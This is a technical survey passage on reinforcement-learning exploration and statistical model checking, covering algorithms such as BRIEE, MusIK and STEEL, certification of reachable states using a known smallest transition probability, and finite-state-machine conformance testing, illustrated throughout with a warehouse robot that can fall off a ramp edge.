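*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) found that BRIEE, the optimistic algorithm that trains its decoder against an adversary, also solved locks of up to 100 steps and needed fewer episodes than HOMER. The HOMER results came from the earlier experiments, not a new run. Those experiments stopped at half the best reward, whereas BRIEE had to reach all of it, so any bias in the comparison probably favours HOMER.

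BRIEE looks for reward and builds no policy cover, but in this lock reward is a good measure of coverage. An agent can earn the final reward only by staying in good states for all 100 steps, so a policy that always earns it visits every good state half the time. Few environments work like this. In the warehouse, for example, a robot could deliver every box without going near the ramp.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the lock to break the block assumption, so that an observation no longer determines the latent state. On a 30-step version, BRIEE did as well as a learner given the true features, while PPO with the novelty bonus failed completely. HOMER provably fails on this version because it depends on the block assumption. BRIEE's theorem also needs the assumption, so it doesn't guarantee BRIEE's success here.

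Mhammedi and colleagues tested MusIK on locks of 25, 50 and 100 steps, with several episode budgets for each length.

| Lock length | Episode budgets tried for MusIK |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60,000 to 75,000 |
| 50 | 250,000 to 450,000 |
| 100 | 1 million to 1.3 million |

On 100-step locks, MusIK needed almost three times fewer episodes than HOMER and BRIEE, whose results again came from the earlier paper. On short locks, the three did about equally well.

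The budgets grow roughly fourfold each time the length doubles. Doubling the length also doubles the number of states, and under MusIK's theorem the two increases together multiply the number of episodes by about 130,000. For the 100-step lock with ε = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's formula gives about 6 × 10⁴³ episodes, but MusIK succeeded with about a million.

The experiments also used a simplified version of MusIK. The full algorithm works back from each layer to the start, while the simplified one takes the best policy for the previous layer and adds one action. Mhammedi and colleagues say the simplified version works for the lock but not for Block MDPs in general.

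Suppose a robot can press one of three buttons. The first takes it to bay 1 or bay 2, each half the time. The second takes it to bay 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end, and the third does the same for bay 2. Both bays lead to a trapdoor. The best policy for bay 1 presses the second button, and the best policy for bay 2 presses the third. Either policy, extended by one action, reaches the trapdoor 60% of the time, but pressing the first button always leads there. After ten such stages, the simplified method succeeds only 0.6% of the time, while the best policy always succeeds.

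### How the experimenters knew when to stop

Mhammedi and colleagues counted a policy as optimal if its average reward over 50 episodes was 1. By the rule of three, such a policy fails in at most about 6% of episodes, with 95% confidence. The test works because the designers know that 1 is the highest possible reward and that the agent can earn it only by reaching a good state at each of the 100 steps.

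They also used the lock to choose MusIK's settings, such as network size. They tried combinations of settings on the 100-step lock, kept one that found the best policy, and then evaluated it with other random seeds. This is normal practice, but it depends on being able to recognize success. Someone exploring an unknown warehouse could try the same settings but couldn't tell which ones had missed a state.

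MusIK and BRIEE also used decoders that suited the lock. These had exactly three labels per step, the true number of states, and were of a simple type that can undo the lock's rotation.

### Coverage scores in mazes and control tasks

Most researchers in deep reinforcement learning aim for an agent that spreads out widely, rather than for a policy cover. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to make this precise. One is to maximise the entropy of the agent's visits, which is highest when it visits all states equally often. The other is to learn policies that can reach every goal reachable in a bounded expected time.

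Entropy is a poor way to detect a missed state. An agent that visits 299 states equally often scores ln 299, or about 5.700. If it misses one and visits the rest equally often, it scores 5.697. The warehouse's edge would add even less entropy, since no policy reaches it more than once in 1,000 episodes on average.

A simple percentage has the same weakness, because missing one of 299 states still gives 99.7% coverage. It also requires knowing the total number of states. The designer of a maze can count the reachable tiles, but in a control task, where positions and speeds vary continuously, someone must first divide the space into cells, and the score depends on their size. If one cell contains both a safe position and a dangerous one, visiting the safe position marks both as covered.

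Yang and colleagues' 2026 method, SUN, measures novelty similarly. For each visited state in its memory, it counts how many others lie within a fixed radius and treats states with few neighbours as novel. It first rescales the features so that one radius works for all of them. This makes novelty quick to look up, but it assumes that states close together are alike. A robot with one wheel just over the ramp's edge may be only centimetres from where it has driven safely hundreds of times. SUN would count those safe drives as neighbours and treat the accident as familiar the first time it happened.

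SUN also multiplies novelty by reachability, which steers it away from rare states. Suppose the method can tell the warehouse states apart, has learned the reaching probabilities correctly and has seen the edge once. If we ignore the discount for later steps, the edge scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The foot of the ramp scores 0.5 divided by its number of visits, so SUN targets it over the edge until it has been there 500 times. This is sensible for broad exploration, where pursuing a rare state wastes time, but a safety check should often prioritize rare states.

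The mazes that Yang and colleagues added to the usual benchmarks test something the lock leaves out. Besides unreachable states and one-way moves, some have tiles that trigger a random move half the time. In one maze, the agent can enter a room by accident and get stuck there. Methods based only on novelty can spend their exploration on unreachable targets, and these mazes expose that failure because the designers know which tiles the agent can reach.

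### What success on a known list leaves untested

A failed test is strong evidence against an exploration method. PPO and PCID missed states that a good policy reaches half the time, so the fact that either one has stopped finding new states is not enough to show that it has found them all.

A successful test is harder to interpret because the lock has no rare states: every μ(s) is at least 1/2. It tests whether an algorithm can find a long path, not whether it can find a state that even the best policy rarely reaches. MusIK's main theoretical advantage over HOMER is that it needs no lower bound on η_min, but the lock can't show whether this matters in practice because such a bound easily holds there.

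The two-warehouse argument also applies to the lock. If the designers added a dangerous state that even the best policy reaches only once in a billion episodes, MusIK's 1.3 million episodes would have at most a 0.13% chance of reaching it, and the results would almost certainly look the same as without it.

A better test for certification would hide states of known rarity in many different locks and record how often the explorer finds them. If it found all of 300 hidden states with μ(s) = 0.01, each in a separate random lock, the rule of three would put its chance of missing another such state at about 1% or less. Unlike the theorems, this test would give a measured error rate at a feasible number of episodes. That rate would apply only to states hidden in the same way, and the designers can't know whether the states in a real warehouse are.

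## Black-box model checking with a known smallest transition probability

Someone exploring an unfamiliar warehouse without a list of its states can still tell, with stated confidence, when they have found them all if they know a positive number p_min such that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. The argument comes from statistical model checking, which can test systems whose inner workings are unknown.

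### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

Model checking determines whether a system has a given property, for example whether its probability of ever crashing is below 1%. The classical method computes this from a full list of states and transition probabilities. Statistical model checking instead runs the system many times and gives an estimate with an error bound. The usual goal is a "probably approximately correct" result, such as an interval of width 0.02 that contains the true probability with 95% confidence.

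Estimating the probability of reaching a state is easy when the policy is fixed and every run has the same length. If right-right-left takes the warehouse robot to the foot of the ramp in 4,950 of 10,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability between 0.481 and 0.509 with 95% confidence, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about the warehouse to apply it.

Runs of unlimited length are harder because the tester has to decide when to stop each one. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a run that keeps moving between two states, t and u. The run may be stuck there forever, or either state may have a rare exit to the state the tester cares about. If there is an exit, the run will eventually take it, so the probability of reaching that state is 1 instead of 0.5.

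The conclusions a tester can draw depend on what they know in advance. A successor is a state that can follow a given state and action.

| Setting | What the tester knows | What the tester has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| White box | all successors and their probabilities | nothing |
| Grey box | the successors of each state and action, or at least how many there are | the probabilities |
| Black box | a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability | the successors and their probabilities |

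In all three settings, the tester can see the current state and knows which actions are available there. The black-box setting includes p_min because without it, by the two-warehouse argument, no finite amount of data can rule out a rare exit.

### When a state and action have no unseen successor

Suppose the robot has tried one action in one state k times. The chance that it has missed a successor of this state-action pair follows in three steps:

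1. Each successor has a probability of at least p_min, and the probabilities sum to 1, so there are at most 1/p_min successors.
2. The chance that a particular successor never appears in k samples is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ.
3. Adding this up over all successors, the chance that any of them is missing is at most (1/p_min)(1 − p_min)ᵏ.

For example, if p_min = 0.01, an environment with 100 states and two actions has 200 state-action pairs. Dividing a total error of 5% equally among them allows each pair an error of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The smallest k that satisfies 100 × 0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.00025 is 1,284, so each pair needs 1,284 samples, or 256,800 in total.

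*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) divides the permitted error in the same way, and its formula also gives 1,284. The calculation holds even if the robot uses earlier results to decide where to go, because what follows a pair depends only on that pair.

In the grey-box setting, the robot knows how many possible successors each action has in a given state, so it can stop trying an action there once it has seen them all. A right turn at the top of the ramp has two possible outcomes, and the robot needs about 500 turns on average to see both. It is then certain that there is no third. A left turn has only one outcome, so a single turn is enough.

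### Closing the reachable set

Checking every state-action pair this way shows when the list of states is complete. The robot starts with only the dock on its list. It tries every action in every listed state k times and adds each new state it sees. The list is closed when every pair, including those for newly added states, has k samples.

If the robot has missed no successor, a closed list contains every reachable state. The start is on the list, and every transition from a listed state leads to another listed state, so no sequence of actions can leave the list. The robot has then achieved complete discovery without needing to know η_min or the number of states.

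It did use the number of pairs to divide the error. If that number is unknown, Kueffner and colleagues suggest allocating half the permitted error to the first 1,000 states, a quarter to the next 1,000 and so on. With two actions per state, the first 1,000 states then need 1,582 samples per pair instead of 1,284, so not knowing the number of states increases the sample count only modestly.

In the ten-state warehouse, the smallest transition probability is 0.002, for going over the edge. The robot still has a turn to make in six states, so there are 12 state-action pairs. With p_min = 0.002 and a total error of 5%, each pair needs 5,842 samples, which takes about 47,000 episodes. If the robot turns right 5,842 times at the top of the ramp, the chance that it never goes over the edge is less than 1 in 100,000.

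A wrong value of p_min makes the certificate unreliable, and nothing in the data reveals the error. If the robot assumes p_min = 0.01 in this warehouse, it stops after 1,004 samples per pair and has a 13% chance of certifying a list without the edge. If it assumes 0.05, it stops after 166 samples per pair, and the chance rises to 72%.

### Rare transitions and rare states

The number of episodes needed can depend on how far a state is from the start, even though the number of samples per pair doesn't. Suppose a robot climbs a staircase with a 1% chance of success at each step, and otherwise slides back to the dock and stays there for the rest of the episode. Every transition has a probability of at least 0.01, but the fifth step has μ(s) = 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. To try two actions there 1,284 times each, the robot needs about 2.6 × 10¹³ episodes. At a million episodes per second, that takes ten months,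 and the same test on the tenth step takes 8 billion years.

In general, a state h transitions from the start can have μ(s) as low as p_min^h, so closing the list can take a number of episodes exponential in h. The robot doesn't issue a false certificate in this case, because it detects that some pairs have too few samples, but it may never issue a certificate. A simulator that can start from any state would let the robot collect its 1,284 samples on the tenth step as quickly as at the dock.

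The exponential case is only the worst case. In the 100-step combination lock, every nonzero transition probability is either 1/2 or 1, so the formula allows μ(s) to be as low as about 10⁻³⁰, but its true minimum is 1/2. If an agent could see the lock's states, 17 samples per state-action pair, or about 50,000 in total, would be enough to close the list with 95% confidence.

A bound on η_min doesn't imply one on p_min. Suppose a left turn from the dock, which normally leads to the main aisle, leads to the side aisle once in a million episodes. The robot can always reach the side aisle by turning right, so η_min is unchanged, but p_min falls to 0.000001. An explorer that relies on η_min can find all ten states and still miss this transition. If p_min is correct, a closed list contains every state and every transition.

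### Stopping a run that is stuck

Daca and colleagues used p_min to decide when to end a run of a Markov chain. Their method looks for a set of states that the run keeps revisiting without leaving. If the set has an exit, at least one of its states leads out with probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing that exit in k visits to the state is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence that the run cannot leave the set. The factor 1/p_min is absent because one observed exit is enough to show that the set is open.

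A run can pass through many such sets before it reaches one it really can't leave, and the method could mistake any of them for final. It therefore requires more visits each time a new candidate appears. An earlier method set the amount of sampling in advance from p_min and the number of states, which comes to 10²⁰ runs for p_min = 0.01 and ten states. Daca and colleagues report that their method was faster than previous methods on most of a standard benchmark suite, partly because even very large systems often have small final sets that runs reach quickly.

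This rule certifies less than a closed list, because it shows only that the current run won't find any more states. Another run may take a different branch at the start and reach new ones.

### Bounds for every policy

Ashok and colleagues extended the approach to MDPs, where the tester wants the highest probability of reaching a target under any policy. Their algorithm counts how often each successor follows each pair and computes a lower bound on each transition probability. For each pair, these lower bounds add up to less than 1. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target by assigning all the leftover probability to the target, and a lower bound by assigning none of it to the target.

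In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. After five tries, one has reached the target and four have reached the dead end. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48 at 90% confidence, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound for the target drops from 1 to 0.68. After 500 tries, the interval is about 0.1 wide. The previous algorithm needed more than a billion steps before it could change its bounds.

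The method was tested on 16 benchmarks, with 30 minutes for each. In grey-box mode, 15 intervals were narrower than 0.01. In black-box mode, only six were narrower than 0.1, and five never improved on the trivial interval from 0 to 1. The table shows four examples.

| Benchmark | Number of states | Share of states found, black box | Interval width, black box | Interval width, grey box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
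| pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.009 | 0.0006 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 100% | 0.87 | 0 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 4% | 0.026 | 0 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 21% | 1 | 0 |

The width of the interval does not show how many of the states the algorithm has found. On rabin-3, it found only 4% of the states but got a fairly precise answer, because it ignored parts of the system that could barely affect the target. On wlan-0, it found every state, but its interval for the target was almost uninformative because the data could not rule out further transitions. In grey-box mode, where it knew how many successors to expect, it got the exact answer.

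I would treat the black-box widths as approximate. Kueffner and colleagues consider the 2019 method sound but found that its original code didn't divide the permitted error correctly.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) applies the same assumption to long-run average reward, where a single missed transition can matter even more. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every delivery but has a 0.002 chance per trip of a crash that permanently ends its work. Its long-run average reward is zero, but a model that lacks the crash would give a positive number, however precisely it estimated everything else.

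### Better estimates from the same samples

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) noticed in *What Are the Odds?* that most of these algorithms used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives loose bounds for rare events. In their example, someone throws a die five times without getting a one. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the probability of a one, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count, gives 0.45. After 1,000 throws without a one, the bounds are 0.039 and 0.003. Better intervals and more use of the system's known structure reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

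In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues used confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the tester looks at the data. Their best method also bounds the average value of the next state directly, rather than through separate transition probabilities, which helps most when an action has many successors. On average, this method needed 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method did best on each benchmark, while the 2019 method needed 50 times as many.

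These savings apply in the grey-box setting, once the tester knows the successors. They only slightly reduce the number of samples needed to confirm that a list of successors is complete. By the rule of three, ruling out even one unseen successor with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 samples at 95% confidence, whatever the method.

Estimating transition probabilities precisely can even be a slower way to close a pair than counting samples. Kueffner and colleagues describe a test that stops once the lower bounds on the probabilities of all observed successors add up to at least 1 − p_min, which leaves too little probability for another successor. For a pair with two equally likely successors and p_min = 0.01, this test would need about 258,000 samples using Hoeffding's inequality at the confidence used above, while counting needs only 1,284.

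### Certifying that a policy reaches its target

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can prove that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1, for example that a robot eventually returns to its charger.

Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale. It gives every state a rank of zero or more, and from every state outside the target, the expected rank must fall by at least a fixed amount in one step. Since ranks can't go below zero, the robot can't stay outside the target forever. Suppose each attempt to dock succeeds with probability 0.1, and the robot has rank 10 while undocked and 0 once docked. Its expected rank after an attempt is 0.9 × 10 = 9, a drop of 1.

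The paper's first result is negative and follows the two-warehouse argument. Consider a system that waits in one state and moves to the target with probability ε at each step. Until it moves, the data are the same as for a system that never moves, which has no valid certificate. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, any sample limit based only on the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence will be too low for some systems. Akshay and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to learn a certificate, or to check a supplied one, within such a limit.

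The argument about checking is sound, but this example alone doesn't show that learning is impossible. A learner could guess rank 1 for the waiting state and rank 0 for the target, and this ranking is a valid certificate for every ε above zero.

A slightly larger example fixes this. Suppose there are two waiting states, x and y. Either x leads to y and y to the target, or y leads to x and x to the target, and each of these moves has probability ε. A valid certificate must rank x above y in the first case and y above x in the second. Until the first rare move occurs, the data are the same in both cases, so no guessed ranking is valid in both.

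If p_min is known, the number of samples that is enough can be calculated in advance. Let D be the smallest number such that every state has a path to the target of at most D steps. From any state, the policy reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_minᴰ, so the expected number of steps to the target is at most D/p_minᴰ.

The construction has three steps:

1. Estimate all transition probabilities from samples.
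2. In the estimated model, compute each state's expected number of steps to the target and use it as the rank. The expected rank then drops by exactly 1 per step.
3. Add up the errors in all the transition probabilities. If this total is less than 1/B, where B is the highest rank, the ranks are also a valid certificate for the real system.

The third step works because the errors can change the expected next rank by at most B times their total. If that product is below 1, the rank still drops in expectation.

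The number of samples needed grows exponentially with D. For p_min = 0.01 and D = 3, the theorem requires a total error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes more than 10¹⁵ samples. D is also unknown, and the learner may have to assume that it is one less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is necessary.

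The theorem also assumes that the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, which is what the certificate is supposed to establish. For a policy that might not reach the target, the condition in step 3 is more useful because it requires neither this assumption nor p_min. A tester can estimate the model, compute the ranks and check the condition. If the condition doesn't hold, they can collect more data and try again, as long as they divide the permitted error among the attempts. They need p_min only to work out beforehand how much data will be enough.

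This is possible because the evidence for reaching the target consists of transitions that do occur. Rare unseen transitions between listed states add only a small error, since no listed state has a rank above B. A state that isn't on the list has no rank, so the tester still needs a complete list, and confirming from black-box data that the list is complete again requires p_min. But if the complete list contains the fallen robot, which can't get back to its charger, no certificate exists, even for a policy that never goes near the ramp.

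Akshay and colleagues computed ranks for seven small models and then changed the transition probabilities slightly to represent the real system. The ranks remained valid in all seven, although the condition in step 3 held in only four. They conclude that the condition is conservative.

But these tests used only one change per model, whereas the condition must allow for every change of the same size. For example, a waiting state with a 0.01 chance of moving to the target has B = 100, and the condition permits a total error below 0.01. An error of 0.02 can remove the transition by lowering the chance of moving by 0.01 and raising the chance of staying by 0.01. The condition is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible in this case.

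### Where a value for p_min could come from

Like a bound on η_min, a value for p_min has to come from knowledge of how the system works, not from exploration. Daca and colleagues give two examples. In chemical reaction systems, people typically know bounds on the reaction rates. For models written in the language of the model checker PRISM, one can infer p_min from the model's text without listing every state.

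A simulator's source code may give p_min in the same way, for instance if one line makes the robot slip with probability 0.002. Finding p_min is harder if the code draws the floor's friction from a bell curve and the robot falls only at extreme values. The code then doesn't state the probability of a fall, which may be tiny. The probabilities of independent events in one step also multiply, so three independent faults with probability 0.01 each occur together with probability one in a million.

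p_min also depends on the length of a step. If a wheel locks once in 100 hours of driving on average, the probability that it locks is about 1 in 6,000 in a one-minute step and 1 in 360,000 in a one-second step. The shorter step makes p_min 60 times smaller, so each pair needs at least 60 times as many samples.

For a physical robot, I think p_min is usually very hard to justify. Setting it to 0.01 means claiming that no turn in the warehouse has an accident probability between zero and 1%, but many serious accidents are rarer than that. Kueffner and colleagues quote an argument that the grey-box setting is more realistic for systems with uncertain error rates, since engineers may know what can happen without knowing how often. That helps with anticipated failures, but a complete list of successors must include the robot going over the edge, so whoever writes the list must already know about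 the danger that exploration was supposed to find.

Learned models don't solve this. A neural network that predicts the next state typically gives almost every outcome some small positive probability, and the smallest of these depends on how the network was trained, not on the warehouse. Rounding all values below 0.01 down to zero guarantees p_min = 0.01 for the model, but the warehouse may still have transitions less likely than that.

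All the methods above require the tester to see which state the system is in, but a robot with a camera has only its decoder's labels. If the decoder gives the foot of the ramp and the edge the same label, the robot can still close a list of nine labels, no matter how many samples it collects and even if its p_min is correct. The labels also may not have fixed transition probabilities, because when one label covers two states, what happens next can depend on which of them the robot is in, and therefore on how it got there.

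Someone who can't justify a p_min can choose a threshold q and use it in the same calculation instead. A pair has at most 1/q successors with probability q or more, so the derivation needs no assumption about the rarest transition. A closed list then contains, with the stated confidence, every state the robot can reach using only transitions with probability at least q.

This claim is true but weaker. With q = 0.01, the robot can correctly make it after finding nine of the ten warehouse states, because the transition to the edge has a probability of 0.002. The claim can also leave out easy-to-reach states that lie behind rare transitions, such as the trapdoor behind the conveyor's 1,000 bays. In practice the robot would find the trapdoor as soon as it acted in any bay, but the guarantee doesn't cover this.

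## Deterministic latent dynamics: when the search can be finished

Closing a list of states is easiest when transitions are deterministic (p_min = 1). Each action then has only one possible outcome in each state, so one trial per state-action pair shows the successor with no chance of error. With p_min = 0.01, the robot needed 1,284 trials per pair and still had up to a 5% chance of error.

Determinism also rules out rare states. If every episode starts in the same state, a given action sequence always leads to the same result. For each state s, either some action sequence reaches it every time and μ(s) is 1, or no policy ever reaches it and μ(s) is 0. The two-warehouse argument no longer applies, because it needs a state whose μ(s) is positive but tiny.

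### Closing a list of six states

Suppose a robot runs on rails in a depot, starts every episode at its dock, and can read a sign that names its current state. It has two actions, left and right.

| State | Shortest route from the dock | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | none | aisle | dock |
| aisle | left | dock | shelf |
| shelf | left, right | lift | dock |
| lift | left, right, left | upper floor | dock |
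| upper floor | left, right, left, left | dock | over the edge |
| over the edge | left, right, left, left, right | over the edge | over the edge |

The robot starts with only the dock on its list and has to fill in the last two columns. In each episode it drives to a listed state by a known route and takes one action it has not yet tried there. After 12 episodes and 42 actions, it has filled in all 12 entries, and every entry is a listed state. The list is therefore closed, so the robot has found every reachable state.

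The certificate is valid only if the robot fills in the whole table. If it skips one trial, the right turn on the upper floor, it finds five states and misses an accident that a policy can cause in every episode. A robot that chooses each of its five turns per episode by coin flip goes over the edge once in 32 episodes on average and has no comparable way to tell when it has finished.

When transitions between hidden states are deterministic, Du and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee that PCID's policy cover reaches every state with probability 1. An action sequence from a fixed start reaches a given state either always or never, so the probability of reaching it cannot be off by a small additive error.

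### When the decoder merges two states

A robot with a camera can still complete its list of labels when the decoder has given two states the same label, as it could with a known p_min. For example, if the decoder labels pictures from over the edge as "dock", the list has five labels and none for the accident.

Determinism offers a partial check on whether a label covers more than one state. A left turn at the dock leads to the aisle, but a left turn over the edge leads nowhere. If the robot reaches the label "dock" by both routes and tries "left" each time, it sees two different outcomes. Under deterministic dynamics, one state can't produce both, so the label must cover two states. The robot would miss this if it tried each action only once per label.

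*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) discusses an environment in which an incorrect model passes this check. The environment has two loops of 13 states each. Every action moves the agent along its loop, except at one junction in each loop, where one of the two actions moves it to the other loop. A decoder that gives matching states in the two loops the same label produces a model with 13 states instead of 26. In that model, each combination of label and action still leads to a single next label, but the model omits the agent's ability to choose which loop it is in.

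Lamb and colleagues addressed merged states by predicting an action from two images further apart in time. In this environment, their method returns the 13-state model even with unlimited data from random actions, unless it also uses images more than 132 steps apart.

### STEEL: exploring without a reset

So far the robot has returned to its dock after every episode. Levine and colleagues consider a robot that is never reset and has to learn everything from one unbroken run. Its camera also records things the robot can't influence, such as people walking past or a television in the corner. This noise changes at random and may have a vast number of states, while the robot's controllable state changes deterministically. The block assumption still holds for the controllable state.

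Without a reset, the robot can't repeat a route from a known starting point. Successive images also share the same background, so a classifier could learn to recognise a passer-by instead of the robot's location. The STEEL algorithm solves both problems by making the robot repeat a fixed sequence of actions. Any such sequence eventually takes the robot round a repeating cycle of states, because there are finitely many states and each action has one outcome. The robot then returns to each state on the cycle at regular intervals and can leave enough time between pictures for the background to change.

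STEEL builds a map of states and transitions in rounds:

1. Plan a sequence of actions that includes an untried action, whichever known state the robot starts from. To do this, pick a known state and find the shortest route from it to an untried action. Work out where that route would take the robot from every other known state, and add another route for one of the cases that have not yet met an untried action. Continue until none are left.
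2. Repeat this sequence until the robot has entered a cycle.
3. Find the length of the cycle by testing possible lengths, longest first. For each length, make one pile of images that should all show the same state and another that should show only different ones, then try to train a classifier that separates the piles perfectly. If the length is right, such a classifier exists. If it is too long, both piles contain images of the same state, and a perfect classifier is very unlikely to exist.
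4. Compare the images from each point on the cycle with those of known states in the same way. If a classifier can separate them from the images of every known state, the state is new.
5. Add the cycle to the map. Stop when every action in every known state has a known outcome.

The stopping rule is the same as in the depot. Each round adds at least one transition, so with S states and A actions, STEEL takes at most SA rounds. In an example with six grid states and four moves, there are 24 transitions, and STEEL finishes after 12 rounds. Once the map is complete, STEEL returns to every state to collect more images and trains the final decoder.

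With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned states match the true ones one-to-one, every transition is correct, and the decoder labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of each state's images correctly. This is complete discovery. Ignoring constants and further logarithms, the number of steps is at most

(N·D·S²·A + S²·D/ε + S·t/ε) · log(|F|/δ) + S·A·t · log(N|F|/δ).

Here D is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, and F is the set of candidate classifiers, each of which picks out the images of one state. N and t are bounds the user must supply.

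### What STEEL must know in advance

STEEL needs **an upper bound N on the number of controllable states**, which the depot robot did not need because it could read signs. STEEL uses N to decide how long a cycle could be, so if N is too low, it could mistake a longer cycle for a shorter one. Setting N too high does fairly little harm, since doubling it roughly doubles the largest term in the formula.

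**An upper bound t on the mixing time of the noise.** This bound applies only to the background, not to the robot's own movements.

A user who has no better upper bound on D can use N − 1, because a shortest route never visits a state twice.

The user must also supply candidate classifiers that include a correct one for every state, and the robot must be able to reach every state from every other state.

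Levine and colleagues argue that any algorithm for this setting needs the mixing-time bound or some other information about the noise. Suppose the depot's lamps switch from white to red about once in a million steps and switch back just as rarely. A robot that starts in white light and explores for 10,000 steps will probably never see red light. Red-lit pictures of the aisle might look like aisle pictures in one depot and like shelf pictures in another, but the robot's data would be the same in both. No decoder is accurate on red images in both depots, and in the long run half of all images are red. A bound on the mixing time rules out such rare changes in the background, much as p_min rules out rare transitions.

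They also show why the robot must be able to get back from every state. When it first arrives on the depot's upper floor, it can't tell whether left or right leads over the edge. Any algorithm chooses one of the two with probability at least 1/2, and in a depot where that action leads over the edge, the robot then never gets to try the other. Requiring a way back from every state seriously restricts a safety check, because many accidents are irreversible. The depot robot could explore its edge only because each new episode put it back at the dock.

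### Experiments with STEEL

Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on two kinds of environment. The first is a combination lock with two actions, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The agent sees 512 bits. One bit corresponds to each latent state, and the rest are noise that changes gradually. In the second, the agent sees nine copies of a maze with 68 positions. It controls its position in one copy, while the positions in the other eight change at random.

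| Environment | Latent states | Steps in one fixed environment | Average steps when the environment varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 20 | 1.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Lock | 30 | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| Lock | 40 | 7.9 million | 9.6 million |
| Maze | 68 | 41.0 million | 41.3 million |

Each entry in the last two columns comes from 20 runs, and STEEL found the correct states, transitions and decoder in all 160. An agent acting at random would get from the first state of the 40-state lock to the last without a mistake about once in 10¹² attempts.

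These runs used the sample sizes from the proof, so the guarantee applies to them. For the 40-state lock, the formula gives about 70 million steps, within a factor of ten of the actual number. The corresponding gap for MusIK on the 100-step lock was a factor of more than 10³⁷.

The guarantee still requires more steps. Earlier methods without one solved the maze in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps, although it also helped that their neural networks favoured attending to a single maze.

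The experiments were easy partly because every candidate classifier read one bit of the observation, so there were only a few hundred to choose from. The experimenters had also programmed the noise, so they could calculate a valid bound on its mixing time. For richer classifiers, training can become computationally intractable, because STEEL needs a procedure that finds a perfect classifier whenever one exists.

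### States that look alike

STEEL assumes that a single image identifies the controllable state, but this doesn't hold for many devices. A finite-state machine responds to each input by producing an output and moving to its next state, both of which depend only on the input and the current state. The tester sees the outputs but not the state.

Two states can look alike until the tester provides the right input. In the turnstile example from *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024), inserting a coin unlocks the turnstile but produces no visible response, and only pushing the bar shows whether it is locked.

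This invalidates the closure argument. The depot robot could stop because it recognised every place it reached, but a tester who sees a familiar output may be in a familiar state or in a new one that will behave differently several inputs later.

Even when transitions are deterministic, Vaandrager and Melse explain, no finite set of tests can prove a machine correct without further assumptions. If the longest test has 1,000 inputs, a faulty machine could behave correctly for the first 1,000 and fail on the next. The usual assumption is that the machine has at most m states. Vaandrager and Melse trace tests based on this assumption back to Edward Moore's 1956 thought experiments, which included machines that work like combination locks.

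### A secret sequence of eight digits

Suppose a warehouse vehicle has a keypad with ten digits, and every key press should produce a beep. One faulty vehicle has a secret eight-digit code that releases its brakes. It beeps normally until someone completes the code, so it has eight states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far (0 to 7). The correct vehicle has only one state.

There are 100 million possible eight-digit codes, each corresponding to a different faulty vehicle with eight states. If a tester leaves out one code, the vehicle with that code passes every test, so the tester has to enter every code to rule out all faulty vehicles with at most eight states. Overlapping the codes saves some work if the vehicle checks the last eight digits after every key press. But each press completes at most one new code, so the tester still needs at least 100 million presses, which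 would take more than three years at one per second, or more than 30 years if the codes had nine digits.

Now suppose a display shows how many digits are correct. The tester can try all ten digits in each of the eight states, which takes 80 trials and, with a reset before each trial, at most 360 key presses. The transitions are the same as before and the right code still releases the brakes every time, so the difference comes from being able to read the state. HOMER and MusIK could likewise solve a 100-step combination lock because each observation carried information about the current state.

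### Test suites and extra states

After exploration, a tester can treat the learned model as a specification and check whether the real machine matches it. How many tests does this take if the model has n states but the machine may have up to m?

According to Vaandrager and Melse, Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) independently found a systematic testing method. The tester drives the machine to each known state, enters every sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs, and then enters further inputs to check which state the machine has reached. The size of the test suite is polynomial in the size of the model for a fixed number of extra states, but it grows exponentially with m − n, the number of extra states allowed.

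*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case length of such a test suite as order k^(m−n+1)·n³, where k is the number of inputs. For the vehicle, k = 10, n = 1 and m = 8, which gives 10⁸ again. The next table applies the formula, without constants, to a learned network-server model with 55 states and 13 inputs.

| Extra states allowed | Worst-case length of the test suite |
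|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 million |
| 1 | 28 million |
| 2 | 370 million |
| 5 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

A small allowance for extra states is hard to justify because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out, one extra yes-or-no variable in the software can double the number of states. For this server, doubling would mean 55 extra states and a test suite longer than 10⁶⁷.

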